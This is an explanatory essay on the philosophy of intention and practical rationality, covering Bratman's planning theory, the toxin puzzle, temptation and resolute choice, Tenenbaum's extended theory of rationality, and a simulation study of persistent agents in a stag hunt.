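A choice between equally good options is a better test. Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) describes a traveller who intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. He can get from his hotel to the airport by cab, which is faster, or by bus, which is cheaper. Suppose he weighs speed against cost and finds the cab and the bus equally good.

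His beliefs and desires now favour neither option, but he can still decide. If he decides on the cab, he looks up the number of a cab firm, stops reading the bus timetable and tells his wife when to expect him. His intention settles the question without making him like cabs any more than he did before.

Expected-utility theory permits him to take either, and a utility theorist may correctly say that a coin toss could settle the choice, but that doesn't describe the state he is in after choosing. The theorist may also point out that once he has booked the cab, cancelling it would be a nuisance, which makes the cab the better option. But he booked the cab because he had already decided to take it.

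Another reply is that he has acquired a belief that he will take the cab, but his only evidence for it is his own decision. The utility theorist could call the decision a new desire, but it would be an odd one, since it wouldn't change how good he thinks either option is and would do what Bratman says intentions do.

### The video game

Bratman uses a video game to argue against what he calls the Simple View, that a person does something intentionally only if he intends to do exactly that. The view is appealing if intentions are separate states of mind.

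A player in a difficult game tries to guide a missile into a target. He doubts he will succeed, but he hits the target through skill and in the way he was trying to, so he hits it intentionally. The Simple View implies that he intended to hit it, which is acceptable so far.

Next he plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. He still hits target 1 intentionally, so on the Simple View he intends to hit it. He tries just as hard to hit target 2, so he must intend to hit that as well.

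In the last version the machines are linked, and he knows that they will shut down if he is about to hit both targets. There is a reward for hitting either one. Suppose he has an independent 30 per cent chance with each hand. Playing both games gives him a 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42 per cent chance of hitting exactly one target, compared with 30 per cent if he plays only one game, so it is sensible to play both.

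He hits target 1, again intentionally. The Simple View now implies that he intended to hit target 1 and, by the same reasoning as before, that he intended to hit target 2. But he knew that he couldn't hit both, and it is irrational to intend two things that one knows to be incompatible. His strategy was not irrational, so he can't have had both intentions. We have no more reason to attribute one to him than the other, so he had neither, even though he hit target 1 intentionally.

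A defender of the Simple View could say that the player intentionally hit only "one of the two targets". That would be right if he had fired one shot at a pair of targets close together. But he was watching each target separately and correcting his aim towards it, and he stopped because he saw that he had hit target 1. The defender could instead say that the reward justifies having inconsistent intentions. Bratman answers that the player only needs to try to hit each target to get the reward, and that he can intend to try for each without intending to hit each.

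If he intended to hit target 1, he would have to rule out anything incompatible with hitting it, including hitting target 2. Merely trying to hit target 1 doesn't require this, although trying to do something is usually the best evidence that a person intends to do it. Bratman says that target 1 is within the "motivational potential" of the man's intention to try, which means that the man can hit it intentionally while carrying out that intention. Bratman admits that the phrase is only a placeholder for a fuller theory.

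In a remark that Di Nucci quotes, Bratman says he doesn't deny that Strategic Bomber kills the children intentionally. The example explains how he can say this. When we call an action intentional, we are often concerned with who is responsible for it, whereas saying what someone intends describes how he plans. Strategic Bomber can't escape responsibility by pointing out that the deaths weren't part of his plan.

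### Consistency, coherence and stability

Anscombe started from what people are doing, and Bratman starts from what they intend to do later. This makes it easier for him to account for someone who intends to do something next month but has done nothing about it yet, although Sergio Tenenbaum has argued that we can do without such intentions about the future. Bratman asks why people don't just wait until the time comes to decide what to do. One reason is that deliberation takes time, and people often have little of it when they need to act. The other is that they need to coordinate what they do on different days, and to coordinate with each other.

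The traveller's plan to fly home is partial, because on Friday he knows he will take the Sunday evening flight but hasn't decided how to get to the airport. The plan is also hierarchical. If he later decides to call a cab, he will call it to get to the airport, and he will go to the airport to fly home. He can change his mind about the cab without giving up the flight, but if he gives up the flight he no longer needs the cab.

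The traveller's plans have to be consistent, which for Bratman means that he could carry them all out together if his beliefs about the world were true. He plans to meet an old friend on Sunday afternoon. He can't also take a limousine that leaves for the airport that afternoon, so he rules it out without comparing its price with the others. Desires don't have to be consistent in this way. Bratman says he can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that there isn't time for both, but it would be irrational to intend both.

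His plans also need means-end coherence, so he has to decide on the means by the time he needs them. On Friday he can leave open how he will get to the airport. If it is nearly six on Sunday and he still intends to catch the flight but refuses to settle on any way of getting there, his plans are incoherent.

Harman and others have argued that these requirements on plans are requirements on beliefs, because someone who intends to do something believes that he will do it. If a man intends to fly home, knows that he must leave at six to do so, and believes that he won't leave at six, his beliefs are inconsistent. On this view, practical reasoning would need no special rules. Bratman replies that intention doesn't always involve such a belief. A man may intend to stop at a bookshop on his way home but doubt that he will, because he tends to forget everything once he gets on his bicycle. In a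 review of Bratman's 2018 book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Millgram reports a further reply, that people can be wrong about what they intend, so a person's beliefs may be consistent while his plans are not.

Plans must also be somewhat stable, meaning that the planner doesn't keep reconsidering them. If the traveller reconsidered his decision to fly home every time he thought of it, neither he nor his wife, who is meeting him, could arrange anything around it.

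### When to reconsider

Bratman thinks that some events should make us reconsider a plan. If the traveller learns that the airline has cancelled his flight, he can no longer rationally intend to take it, so he has to reconsider. He has no cause to reconsider if he learns of another reason to be home on Sunday. The hard cases are those where the news counts against the plan but doesn't make it impossible.

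Suppose while he is with his friend he hears about a shared van that also leaves at six. It costs $15 less than the cab, and if he stopped to compare them he would choose the van. But stopping means interrupting the conversation, finding out whether the van will arrive in time, and perhaps cancelling the cab. If avoiding this trouble is worth more than $15 to him, he does better not to reconsider, even though reconsidering would lead him to change his mind. If the van saved him $60, reconsidering would probably be worth the trouble.

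He can't do this sum every time, because working out whether to reconsider is also deliberation and takes time. People mostly rely on habit. Bratman therefore proposes a test with two levels. We first ask whether a person's habits of reconsidering, or not reconsidering, serve his desires well enough over the long run. If they do, and they lead him not to reconsider on some occasion, then it was reasonable not to. If forming the intention was reasonable too, it is reasonable to carry it out.

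Suppose the traveller comes across a hundred small pieces of news like the van in a year. Looking into one takes time and attention worth $5. In ten of the hundred cases he would find a saving of $35, but he can't tell in advance which ten. Looking into all of them would cost him $500 and save him $350, so he is $150 better off if he habitually ignores them. The habit makes him miss ten savings, each worth $30 after the cost of looking, but by Bratman's test he acts reasonably on those ten occasions too.

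Bratman requires only that a habit's expected benefit exceed "an appropriate threshold", and he doesn't specify how high that is. A low threshold would excuse a good deal of stubbornness, and a high enough one would allow only the best available habits. *Le dilemme de Bratman* also objects that habits are partly outside a person's deliberate control. Under the two-level test, two people who think and do the same things on a Sunday afternoon could differ in rationality because one has better habits.

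There is a more serious problem, which the philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised for a similar theory in ethics. Rule utilitarians say we should keep promises because the practice of keeping them has good results. Suppose someone has made a promise to a dying man on a desert island and can see that breaking it would do more good. If he cares about good results, Smart argued, keeping the promise is mere "rule-worship". In the same way, a person who has a habit because it serves his desires seems to be worshipping the habit if he follows it when he can see that doing so won't serve them.

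Bratman avoids this by limiting the test. If reconsidering would obviously be worth the trouble, and the person has no special reason to distrust his own judgement, he ought to reconsider, whatever his habits are. The philosopher Edward McClennen thought a reasonable person should sometimes stick to a plan even then. The main example in their dispute is the toxin puzzle, in which someone wins money by intending to drink something that will make him ill.

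### Plans as shortcuts

A utility theorist can accept nearly all of this, since the sum about the hundred pieces of news is itself an expected-utility calculation. On this view, plans are shortcuts for agents who can't think quickly enough. An agent with unlimited time and computing power would work out the best action at every moment and would have no use for habits that keep it from reconsidering. It could still prepare for the future by predicting its own later choices.

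Bratman grants a lot of this. He assumes that practical rationality is "at bottom" about satisfying rational desires, although he notes that most of what he says would also fit other views. In *Action, Reason and Will*, Ally (2025) describes the planning theory as an extension of the belief-desire model. The traveller still compares the cab with the bus by weighing what he wants, but his plans determine which options he compares. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) designed a reasoning program in which plans limit further reasoning in much the same way.

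The two theories even agree about most of the traveller's individual choices. When he ignores the van, as far as he knows there is a 10 per cent chance that looking into it would save him $35. The expected benefit is $3.50 and looking costs $5, so a utility theorist will also tell him not to bother. They disagree if he has heard something that raises the chance to a half, and so the expected benefit to $17.50, but out of habit he doesn't stop to think about it. Bratman can say that he acted reasonably because the habit is a good one, while the utility theorist will say that a good habit led him to make a mistake. Not much seems to depend on which of them is right.

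Coordination is harder to treat as a shortcut. Suppose two friends want to have lunch together and like two cafés equally. Each should go wherever the other is going, but if neither has decided, they can't work out where that is, however much they compute. They need to agree on one café and keep to the agreement. The utility theorist can say that after they agree, each expects the other to be there, so going there maximises expected utility. But each expects this only because the other is the kind of person who does what she has decided to do. Bratman makes the same point about one person writing a book, whose early sacrifices are worth making only if he can count on himself not to give up at the first excuse.

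Unlimited computing power would therefore not remove the need to settle things in advance. The utility theorist can still represent a settled decision as a fact about the agent that affects what he and others expect him to do. In a Markov decision process, a designer could include the decision in the state. Bratman can accept this representation, but anyone who adopts it has given up the claim that an agent has only beliefs and desires.

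### Bootstrapping

Even though intentions matter so much, deciding to do something doesn't always give a person a reason to do it, as Bratman himself pointed out in 1987. Suppose that Terror Bomber has every reason not to bomb the school but decides to do it anyway. If his decision gave him a new reason for the raid, he would have strengthened the case for killing children just by making up his mind. Philosophers call creating a reason in this way "bootstrapping", after the impossible feat of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps.

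Bratman replies that intentions provide "framework reasons", which aren't weighed against ordinary reasons. Because the traveller intends to fly home, he needs to work out how to get to the airport, and he has to rule out the afternoon limousine. His intention doesn't make flying home any better. The two-level test also protects against bootstrapping, because it makes carrying out a plan reasonable only if forming the plan was reasonable.

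Means-end coherence doesn't commit Terror Bomber to the raid either. It is incoherent for him to intend to kill the children while refusing to settle on any means of doing so. He can remove the incoherence either by choosing a bomb or by giving up the plan, and giving up the plan is what he has reason to do.

The reply works less well for the choice between the cab and the bus. When the traveller decided on the cab, the two were equally good. If his decision gives him no reason to take the cab, it is hard to say what would be wrong with changing to the bus on a whim. If he has already called the cab, or keeps switching until he misses his flight, the bad consequences explain what is wrong. But if he switches once, before he has arranged anything, a utility theorist will say that nothing is wrong, and that seems sensible.

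### Whether coherence is worth having

Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny have a more general doubt about whether incoherence is itself a fault. If the traveller arranges no transport, the problem seems to be that he will miss his flight and keep his wife waiting. It is unclear why the fact that his plans don't fit together should be a further problem. Similarly, being well organised doesn't make Terror Bomber's raid any better. Kolodny suggests that caring about coherence for its own sake would be caring about "psychic tidiness".

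Raz holds that the value of an end gives us reason to take the means to it, whether or not we intend that end. This accounts well for the traveller who should get to the airport because it is good for him to be home. It accounts less well for people with equally good reasons for two incompatible courses, such as a couple who could move to Lisbon or to Oslo. If one of them learns Portuguese while they look for a flat in Oslo, there is a reason for each step, but the steps don't combine into a move to either city. Raz could answer that learning Portuguese has little value to people who will never live in Portugal. But whether they will live there depends on what they have decided, so this answer also relies on their plans.

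The usefulness of planning doesn't fully answer the doubt, because it shows at most that people do well to be planners in general. It doesn't show that they have a reason to be coherent on an occasion when incoherence would do no harm. This is Smart's problem again. Someone who keeps to a plan only because planning is useful in general is open to the complaint of "plan-worship". According to Millgram, Bratman thinks that his own earlier defence of planning runs into this problem.

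### Governing oneself over time

Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, agrees that the usefulness of planning isn't enough to explain why its rules apply in each case. He adds that a planner who breaks them fails to govern himself. A person governs himself when he acts from his own standpoint, and a planner's standpoint consists largely of his plans. If he intends to fly home on Sunday and also intends to stay with his friend until Monday, he has no standpoint on when to go home, so he can't be acting from one whichever he does.

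Bratman extends this to self-governance over time. A person who makes a plan on Friday, drops it on Saturday for no reason and makes another on Sunday may be coherent at each moment, but he isn't directing his life across the weekend. Bratman compares how one person's plans fit together over time with how several people's plans fit together when they act jointly. He concludes that we should have a modest presumption in favour of keeping the plans we already have. This presumption counts against the traveller who switches to the bus on a whim, though only slightly, because the matter is so small.

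The argument also needs a premise about what people want or value. Bratman holds that a planner has the end of governing himself, and that this end makes sense of the rest of his planning. If so, he always has a reason to keep his plans coherent, even when nothing else depends on it. This reason doesn't add to the case for any particular plan, so it doesn't bring back the bootstrapping problem.

Millgram doubts that people care much about governing themselves. Romances and thrillers are full of characters swept away by passion or emergency, and their popularity suggests that many readers would like to be swept away too. People have children, and take jobs in which their employers can change their schedules at will. With mobile phones, they now rearrange their plans almost from minute to minute. Millgram infers that they care less about self-government than about convenience.

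Some of this evidence is weak. People who enjoy reading about a shipwreck rarely want to be in one, and having children usually takes a lot of planning, even if the children then disrupt the plans. Bratman's earlier account also explains the phone example well. When it takes ten seconds to tell a friend about a change of plan, reconsidering is easier, so people with good habits will reconsider more often. But Millgram only needs some people not to care much about running their own lives, and there surely are such people. Bratman says at one point that he is writing about those who do care, so the others would not have this reason to be coherent.

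Millgram also questions how people come to have the end of self-governance. Bratman might be saying that planners already have it, because this best explains how they plan, but the evidence about romances and phones counts against that. Or he might be saying that planners ought to adopt it because it fits so well with their other ends. Millgram argues that they would then have the same kind of reason to adopt many further ends, and practical reasoning would look very different from Bratman's description of it. Bratman wants to say both, and Millgram suspects that this leaves him with both problems.

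The argument may also be circular. If planning is rational because it is a means to self-governance, we must already have reason to take the means to our ends, which is what Raz disputes. Millgram suggests a version that avoids this problem by treating coherence as a precondition for asking whether someone is rational, rather than as a means to something else. Unless a person's plans are coherent, there is no fact about what he has concluded, and so no conclusion to assess. Bratman is reluctant to argue this way because he thinks some agents don't plan at all, but Millgram replies that coherence could still be a precondition for those who do.

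Millgram also complains that philosophers in this debate concentrate on the rare cases in which there is exactly one means to an end. Somebody waiting for a demonstration to finish so that the trains will run again can wait in a pizza restaurant, but if the pizza is bad or the music unbearable, he can look for somewhere else. The criticism is fair, but it is less of a problem for the planning theory, which only requires a person to settle on some adequate means by the time he needs it.

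Millgram's best example is a battalion commander acting on orders. He isn't governing himself, and his superiors don't want him to. If he accepts an order to take a bridge but makes no arrangements for getting his troops there, he is incoherent in the same way the traveller would be if he made no arrangements for getting to the airport. It would be strange if the traveller's mistake were a failure of self-governance and the commander's were something else. Bratman could return to his earlier explanation, that planning is useful in general, since an army depends on people who carry out their plans. But he had added self-governance because that explanation didn't show what was wrong in the particular case.

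## The toxin puzzle and temptation: when to carry out an intention

Bratman's two-level test covers people who don't stop to reconsider their plans. It is less helpful for someone who has reconsidered and would now rather drop her plan. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, invented an extreme case of this kind. An eccentric billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check whether she has the intention. If she does, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning, and she is then free to change her mind.

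Suppose the million is worth 100 to her and the illness costs her 10. Intending to drink and then drinking is worth 90, intending to drink and then not drinking is worth 100, and failing to form the intention is worth 0. It looks like easy money. But if she judges each act afresh by its consequences, she will reason roughly as Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out:

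1. By tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in her account or not, and drinking can't change that.
2. So she will have no good reason to drink, and the pain will be a good reason not to.
3. She knows all this tonight.
4. Nobody can intend to do what she believes she will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
5. So she can't form the intention, and she won't get the money.

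She might plan to form the intention tonight and drop it in the morning, but if she plans to change her mind, she doesn't intend to drink. She could sign an agreement to give everything she owns to the political party she likes least if she fails to drink. That would give her a reason to drink, but the billionaire's contract forbids such agreements, as well as the use of hypnotists or hired killers.

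Kavka points out that if intentions were commands people give themselves, the woman would only have to watch the clock and give the command at midnight. He concludes that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting. The million dollars gives her a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but she has no reason to drink it. Offering her a million dollars to believe that the Moon is made of cheese would fail in the same way, because the money is no evidence about the Moon. Anscombe's question "Why?" shows the same difficulty, since the woman can't say what she would be drinking the toxin for.

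### A second beer

Temptation is a more familiar case. Bratman's *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998) discusses Ann, who likes to read after dinner but can't concentrate if she has had more than one beer. Before dinner she prefers one beer and a book to two beers and no book. After the first beer at dinner, she briefly prefers a second beer to her book.

Suppose she could have the second beer at eight o'clock, when it would be worth 6 to her, or start reading at nine, which would be worth 10. She discounts each option by dividing its value by one plus the number of hours she has to wait for it.

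- At six, the beer is worth 6 ÷ 3 = 2 and the reading 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5, so she plans to read.
- At half past seven, both are worth 4.
- At eight, the beer is worth 6 and the reading 10 ÷ 2 = 5, so she prefers the beer.
- At bedtime, when she has nothing left to wait for, she ranks the reading above the beer again, by 10 to 6.

Experiments on people and animals have repeatedly found discounting of roughly this shape. If Ann instead discounted by the same percentage for every hour of delay, the ratio between the two values would stay constant, so her preference would never reverse.

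The woman in the toxin puzzle has no such reversal. Her preference not to drink the toxin stays the same tonight, tomorrow and the day after, and the only change is that the money arrives.

### Three policies

McClennen called choosers myopic if they decide afresh each time. Sophisticated choosers foresee what they will prefer later and plan around it. Resolute choosers carry out a plan that was worth adopting, even if they would now prefer something else when judging afresh. The table shows what each type of chooser would end up with, with no discount for delay.

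| Policy | Toxin | Second beer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing afresh | 0 | 6 |
| Planning around later choices | 0 | 9.8 if she can lock the beer away, otherwise 6 |
| Resolute choice | 90 | 10 |

If Ann chooses afresh, she intends to read and then has the beer. Levy notes that the woman with the toxin can't be myopic in this way even if she tries, because intending to drink tomorrow makes her think about what she will prefer tomorrow. A sophisticated Ann might lock up the second bottle at six, with the trouble counting as a loss of 0.2. The toxin contract rules out all such devices, and without them sophistication only lets people foresee their failures. *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control* concludes that standard decision theory predicts that people will give in to temptation, so self-control is what needs explaining.

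A utility theorist can reply that the billionaire is paying people for being ready to do something pointless, so it is no criticism of sensible people that they can't collect. In Ann's case, the theorist can blame the way she discounts the future.

Ann could also resist while acting on what she prefers at eight. Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, considers George Ainslie's suggestion that people treat one choice as a sign of later ones, reasoning that if they hold out now, they will hold out in future. On the numbers above, Ann discounts future evenings so steeply that she would prefer to read only if about 280 of them depended on tonight. Holton asks whether the sign is accurate, since it is unclear that one beer tonight is much evidence of what she will do next month. But he adds that someone who refrains from smoking in order to think of herself as able to refrain really is refraining.

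### Plans that were worth adopting

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) thinks the woman should drink the toxin. He starts with a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week after that, and each man would do better if they harvested together. The neighbour will help first only if he expects help in return. But the farmer is about to retire to Florida and doesn't care about the neighbour, so once his own crops are in, he will gain nothing by helping. If he judges each act by its consequences from that point on, he won't help. The neighbour knows this, so each man harvests alone.

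Gauthier concludes that a person who wants his life to go as well as possible should use that aim to judge ways of deliberating, rather than each act. He should consider the acts that a way of deliberating makes possible as well as the ones it leads to. If the farmer deliberates in a way that leads him to keep sincere assurances, he can give one and get help with his harvest. Gauthier thinks the farmer then has sufficient reason to help in return, although doing so no longer benefits him.

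His test for keeping a commitment is whether someone who carries it out can expect to do better than if he had made no commitment. Suppose a man foolishly promises to meet a friend at a time when he needs to prepare for an important interview. He would have done better to promise nothing, so he may break his word. Suppose instead that he offers $100 for something that is worth $100 to him but that the owner would have sold for $50. He should pay, because he would be no better off if he had made no offer.

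Drinking the toxin easily passes the test, by 90 to 0. Gauthier adds that a miserable night strapped to a couch, with a tube set to release the toxin into one's mouth at eight in the morning, would be worth it if it convinced the billionaire. Simply deciding to drink would avoid that night. But a person strapped to a couch doesn't decide to drink, so the comparison shows only that being forced would be worthwhile. Gauthier replies that anyone who accepts only this conclusion has to treat her own rationality as an opponent to outwit.

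McClennen reached the same conclusion in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He argued that resolute people do better by their own standards than sophisticated ones, who must either pay for locks and contracts or go without. He compared the choice to a coordination problem between a person's earlier and later selves.

Gauthier's test implies that an agent can't sincerely make some threats. Suppose the farmer threatens to let a shared lane fall into disrepair unless his neighbour goes on helping to maintain it, and the neighbour stops anyway. Carrying out the threat would leave the farmer worse off than if he had never made it, so he shouldn't carry it out. Since he can foresee this, he can't sincerely make the threat either. Gauthier, who had earlier defended deterrence as rational, admitted that this result would be somewhat embarrassing.

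The result for Ann is less clear. At eight she values the reading at 5 and the beer at 6, and without a plan she would have had the beer. By her values at that moment, keeping to the plan leaves her worse off than never having made it, so the plan fails Gauthier's test and she may have the beer. Over the whole evening, keeping to the plan is worth 10 and having made no plan is worth 6, so the plan passes. Gauthier needs to measure the whole evening, because a theory on which people should drink the toxin but needn't resist a beer would get both cases backwards.

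### The charge of rule-worship

By the afternoon the woman has her million, and nobody is relying on her to drink the toxin. If she drinks it, she makes herself ill and gains nothing, and Smart's complaint about rule-worship seems to apply to her exactly.

Levy's version of the objection is that a rational course of action can contain an irrational act. Gauthier judges the whole course, intending and then drinking, by comparing its outcome with the outcome of never intending to drink. By the same standard, we should compare the act of drinking with not drinking, and drinking is worse by 10. Gauthier would deny that single acts have a standard of their own. Beliefs can be judged by whether they are true, however they were formed, but he thinks there is no comparable standard for actions. Levy answers that Gauthier has not shown this, and that a claim isn't true just because accepting it is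 useful.

Levy also considers whether the woman has made a promise to herself. He argues that a promise made only to get rich creates at most a self-interested obligation, and by the afternoon her interest lies in staying well.

The objection is strong against drinking the toxin but weaker against the farmer helping his neighbour, who trusted him and has already spent a week working in his fields. Many people would say the farmer owes the neighbour help, but Gauthier sets morality aside and so can't use that reason.

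Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagines two people on a desert island. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb in order to enslave the other. The second man protects himself by becoming disposed to ignore threats, which is the best disposition he could have. In a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If it is rational to act on any disposition that was worth acquiring, it is rational for the second man to ignore this threat and die. Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later revised his view. By the test in *Assure and Threaten*, the man should hand over the coconut, because ignoring the threat would leave him dead, whereas without the disposition he would have been enslaved but alive. The revision doesn't answer Levy, though, since drinking the toxin passes the revised test.

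### Regret at the end of the plan

Bratman agrees with Gauthier that a person shouldn't form an intention if she believes she ought to abandon it when the time comes. According to Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, he finds resolute choice too rigid because it stops people from acting on a new ranking of their options. But he also thinks sophisticated choice can't explain why people should sometimes stick to a plan despite such a ranking. He therefore adds a two-part test: whether the person would be glad at the end if she stuck to the plan, and whether she would regret it at the end if she gave the plan up.

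Ann passes both parts of Bratman's test. At bedtime she will be glad if she has read and sorry if she has had the second beer, so she should keep to her plan at eight. The woman with the toxin fails both parts. If she drinks it, she will lie in bed wishing she hadn't, and if she doesn't, she will have nothing to regret. She may be very glad that she *intended* to drink, but the test concerns whether she will be glad that she drank. So she shouldn't drink, and since she can see this tonight, she can't rationally intend to. Bratman's test gives the answer most people would expect in both cases, though in the toxin case it means missing out on a million dollars.

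A utility theorist might treat Ann's regret as just another unpleasant outcome to include in her sums. At her discount rate, regret at eleven o'clock would have to be worse than −4 to change what she does at eight. Bratman's test doesn't depend on how bad the regret feels, so he has to explain why her view at bedtime should count for more than her view at dinner. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, reports that Bratman later based the test on an account of agential authority, which concerns when an attitude speaks for the agent herself. Hinchman instead explains the stability of intentions by self-trust. For him, the regret a person aims to avoid is regret at having trusted her intention.

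Holton has a counterexample to Bratman's test. Yuri loves both Tonia and Lara. He vows undying commitment to whichever of them he is with, and all three can see that he should settle on one and stay with her. But if he is contented, he won't regret leaving either of them, so he fails the second part of the test. If he is discontented, he will be sorry whatever he does, so he fails the first. Bratman could reply that Yuri would regret a life spent going back and forth. But each switch might be the last, and a contented Yuri wouldn't regret making it.

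### Leaving the question closed

Bales and Handfield (2021) illustrate the remaining problem with Cookie Monster, who has resolved not to eat a cookie but now wants one. Eating it appears rational given his beliefs and desires, but irrational given his resolution, which he made to resist this very temptation.

Holton's *Rational Resolve* (2004) offers a solution based on evidence that temptation changes people's judgements as well as their desires. At eight o'clock, Ann is likely to think that a second beer would do no harm. If she reconsiders, she will decide to have the beer, and reading would then go against her own judgement. Holton argues that it can be rational for her not to reconsider either what to do or what would be best. As long as she reconsiders neither, she hasn't changed her mind, although she would if she thought about it. For Holton, weakness of will is giving up one's resolutions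 too readily, which people can do while acting on what they judge best at the time.

The charge of rule-worship is weaker here because Ann, unlike Smart's promise-keeper on the island, has a reason not to reconsider her intention. She knows at six that she will judge badly at eight.

Levy lists *Rational Resolve*, along with the work of Gauthier and McClennen, among approaches on which drinking the toxin is rational. Someone who had somehow formed the intention and never reconsidered it might drink without going against her judgement. But once she has the money, Holton's reason for not reconsidering doesn't apply to her, because nothing clouds her judgement on the afternoon itself.

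Holton thinks of a resolution as a pair of intentions. Ann intends to read, and she also intends not to let the thought of beer deflect her. In *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016), Alida Liberman objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. If the beer looks harmless to Ann at eight, reconsidering her resolution will look harmless too. Holton can appeal to his view that people keep resolutions by using willpower, a separate capacity that tires like a muscle. A reviewer of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* doubts that the idea of a separate capacity is clear enough yet to test.

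### Simulated hunters that persist

*Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) draws on Bratman and McClennen in a study of software agents. It defines will as persistently pursuing a goal regardless of changes in its costs and benefits. The main test is a stag hunt, in which a hunter can catch a hare alone but needs others to catch a stag. The stag is worth more, but a hunter who goes after it with too few companions gets nothing.

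In a mathematical version with an unlimited population, a fixed share of hunters always hunt the stag and the rest do whatever gets them more. Suppose the stag is the better option once 40 per cent of hunters pursue it. If more than 40 per cent are committed, the rest will join them. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always gets each individual more, so the others exploit the committed cooperators. If 40 per cent are committed, cooperation falls to 40 per cent.

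The simulations put 20 agents, 3 stags and 20 hares on a 20 by 20 grid. A hare is worth 1, and a hunter's share of a stag is normally worth 5. "Willed" agents move towards a target without recalculating. "Rational" agents infer the others' targets from their movements, simulate 15 possible futures at each step and pursue the prey with the highest average reward.

Adding agents committed to stags lowered the group's payoff when two hunters were enough to catch a stag, but every increase in committed agents raised it when five or six were needed. In ten-step episodes where all agents had equally strong will and a stag needed three to seven hunters, groups did best if the agents persisted for about half the episode and then began to recalculate.

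Huang and colleagues also let agents choose their own targets, with stags that took four hunters to catch. When the stag reward was 50, agents that planned once and never reconsidered had an average normalised payoff of 0.782 over 300 episodes, compared with 0.716 for agents that replanned at every step. When the reward was 10, the agents that never reconsidered did worse, scoring 0.510 against 0.607. Huang and colleagues take the result at 50 to validate McClennen's resolute choice empirically.

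That claims too much, because the study measures the effects of persistence and leaves open whether persisting is rational. A willed agent never recalculates, so it never keeps to a plan that it sees it would do better to drop. The "rational" agents are also imperfect maximisers. The researchers attribute these agents' poor results at high rewards to oversensitivity to noise, which a better planner might avoid.

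The payoffs don't fit McClennen's argument very well either. He defends resoluteness as better for the resolute person, but in groups optimised for mixed strengths of will, the most persistent agents usually earned less than the least persistent. And a utility theorist can accept planning once when the stag reward is high, because that policy has the higher expected payoff. She can accept the traveller's habit of ignoring small savings for the same reason.

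## The self-torturer: pursuing ends that are not precisely defined

Ann had an exact plan for the evening: one beer, then her book. Many plans are vaguer. Someone who wants to write a good book or save enough money hasn't settled how good or how much, and no single act will achieve either aim. Warren Quinn, who described the man who turns on radios, also invented a puzzle about such aims. In *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), Sergio Tenenbaum, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, uses the puzzle to argue for a new theory of rationality.

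Tenenbaum (2023) summarises the puzzle in *Precis of rational powers in action*. A scientist offers to attach a device permanently to a woman's body. It gives her electric shocks and has many settings, which she can turn up but never down. Each time she moves up one setting, the scientist pays her $100,000. She can barely feel the difference between one setting and the next, if at all, but the highest settings cause agony.

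Suppose the device has 1,000 settings above zero. Each step up seems sensible, because she gains $100,000 and hardly notices the change. But if she always moves up, she ends with $100 million and would gladly return all of it to have the device removed. She prefers each setting to the one below it, yet she prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. These preferences violate transitivity, so no utility function fits them, but it is much harder to say which of them she ought to give up.

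### Baking a cake

Tenenbaum calls his account the Extended Theory of Rationality. Like expected-utility theory, it concerns how people pursue their ends and leaves open whether the ends are worth pursuing. Utility theory starts from an agent's preferences at a moment, and Bratman adds intentions, but Tenenbaum starts from actions that take time. On his account, an agent reasons from one thing she is doing to another. For example, a cook makes batter because she is baking a cake.

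Brunero, in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, sets out two rules for this reasoning, neither of which requires an agent to do what is best. First, a rational agent takes sufficient means to her end, meaning a set of steps that will together achieve it. Second, when she realises that she can't achieve all her ends together, she gives up at least one of them. The second rule follows from the first, since no steps are sufficient for ends that exclude each other.

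The cook turns on the oven, checks on the cat, whips some eggs, listens to the radio for a while and measures the flour. Checking on the cat and listening to the radio don't help to make the cake, but baking it still limits what she can do in these gaps. She can't spend the afternoon helping a friend to move house, or listen to the radio until the whipped eggs collapse.

The baker's mixer drowns out the radio, so she has to choose between beating the eggs and listening. Going back to the eggs a millisecond later would make no difference to the cake, so at every moment she prefers to go on listening. If she always acts on that preference, she will never bake the cake. She hasn't settled exactly how good the cake must be or when it must be ready, and Tenenbaum concludes that there is no last millisecond at which she could stop listening and still bake an acceptable one. Some stopping points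 are clearly early enough and others are clearly too late, with unclear cases in between.

The theory therefore permits her to go back to the eggs even when she would rather listen to the radio at that moment. If she always had to follow her preference, she could never pursue an end like this one. The theory also requires her to use this permission often enough to get the cake made, but it does not specify when, because making the cake does not depend on her turning from the radio at any exact moment.

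So she can be rational at every moment of the afternoon but irrational over the afternoon as a whole. Each time she chose the radio, she still had time to return to the cake, so no single choice was a mistake. Her mistake was that she never returned to it. People make the same mistake when they spend all day reading one more post before getting back to work.

Chrisoula Andreou, who shares much of this approach, doubts that a person can go wrong over a period without going wrong at some moment in it. In *Instrumental Rationality and Proceeding Acceptably over Time*, Andreou (2023) suggests that proceeding acceptably over time may involve proceeding acceptably at each moment. She relies on Thompson's point that a woman can be crossing a road before she has reached the other side. Similarly, someone who watches television instead of writing her book may already be frittering away her life, and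 so be irrational now, even if we couldn't tell this by looking at a single moment of her evening.

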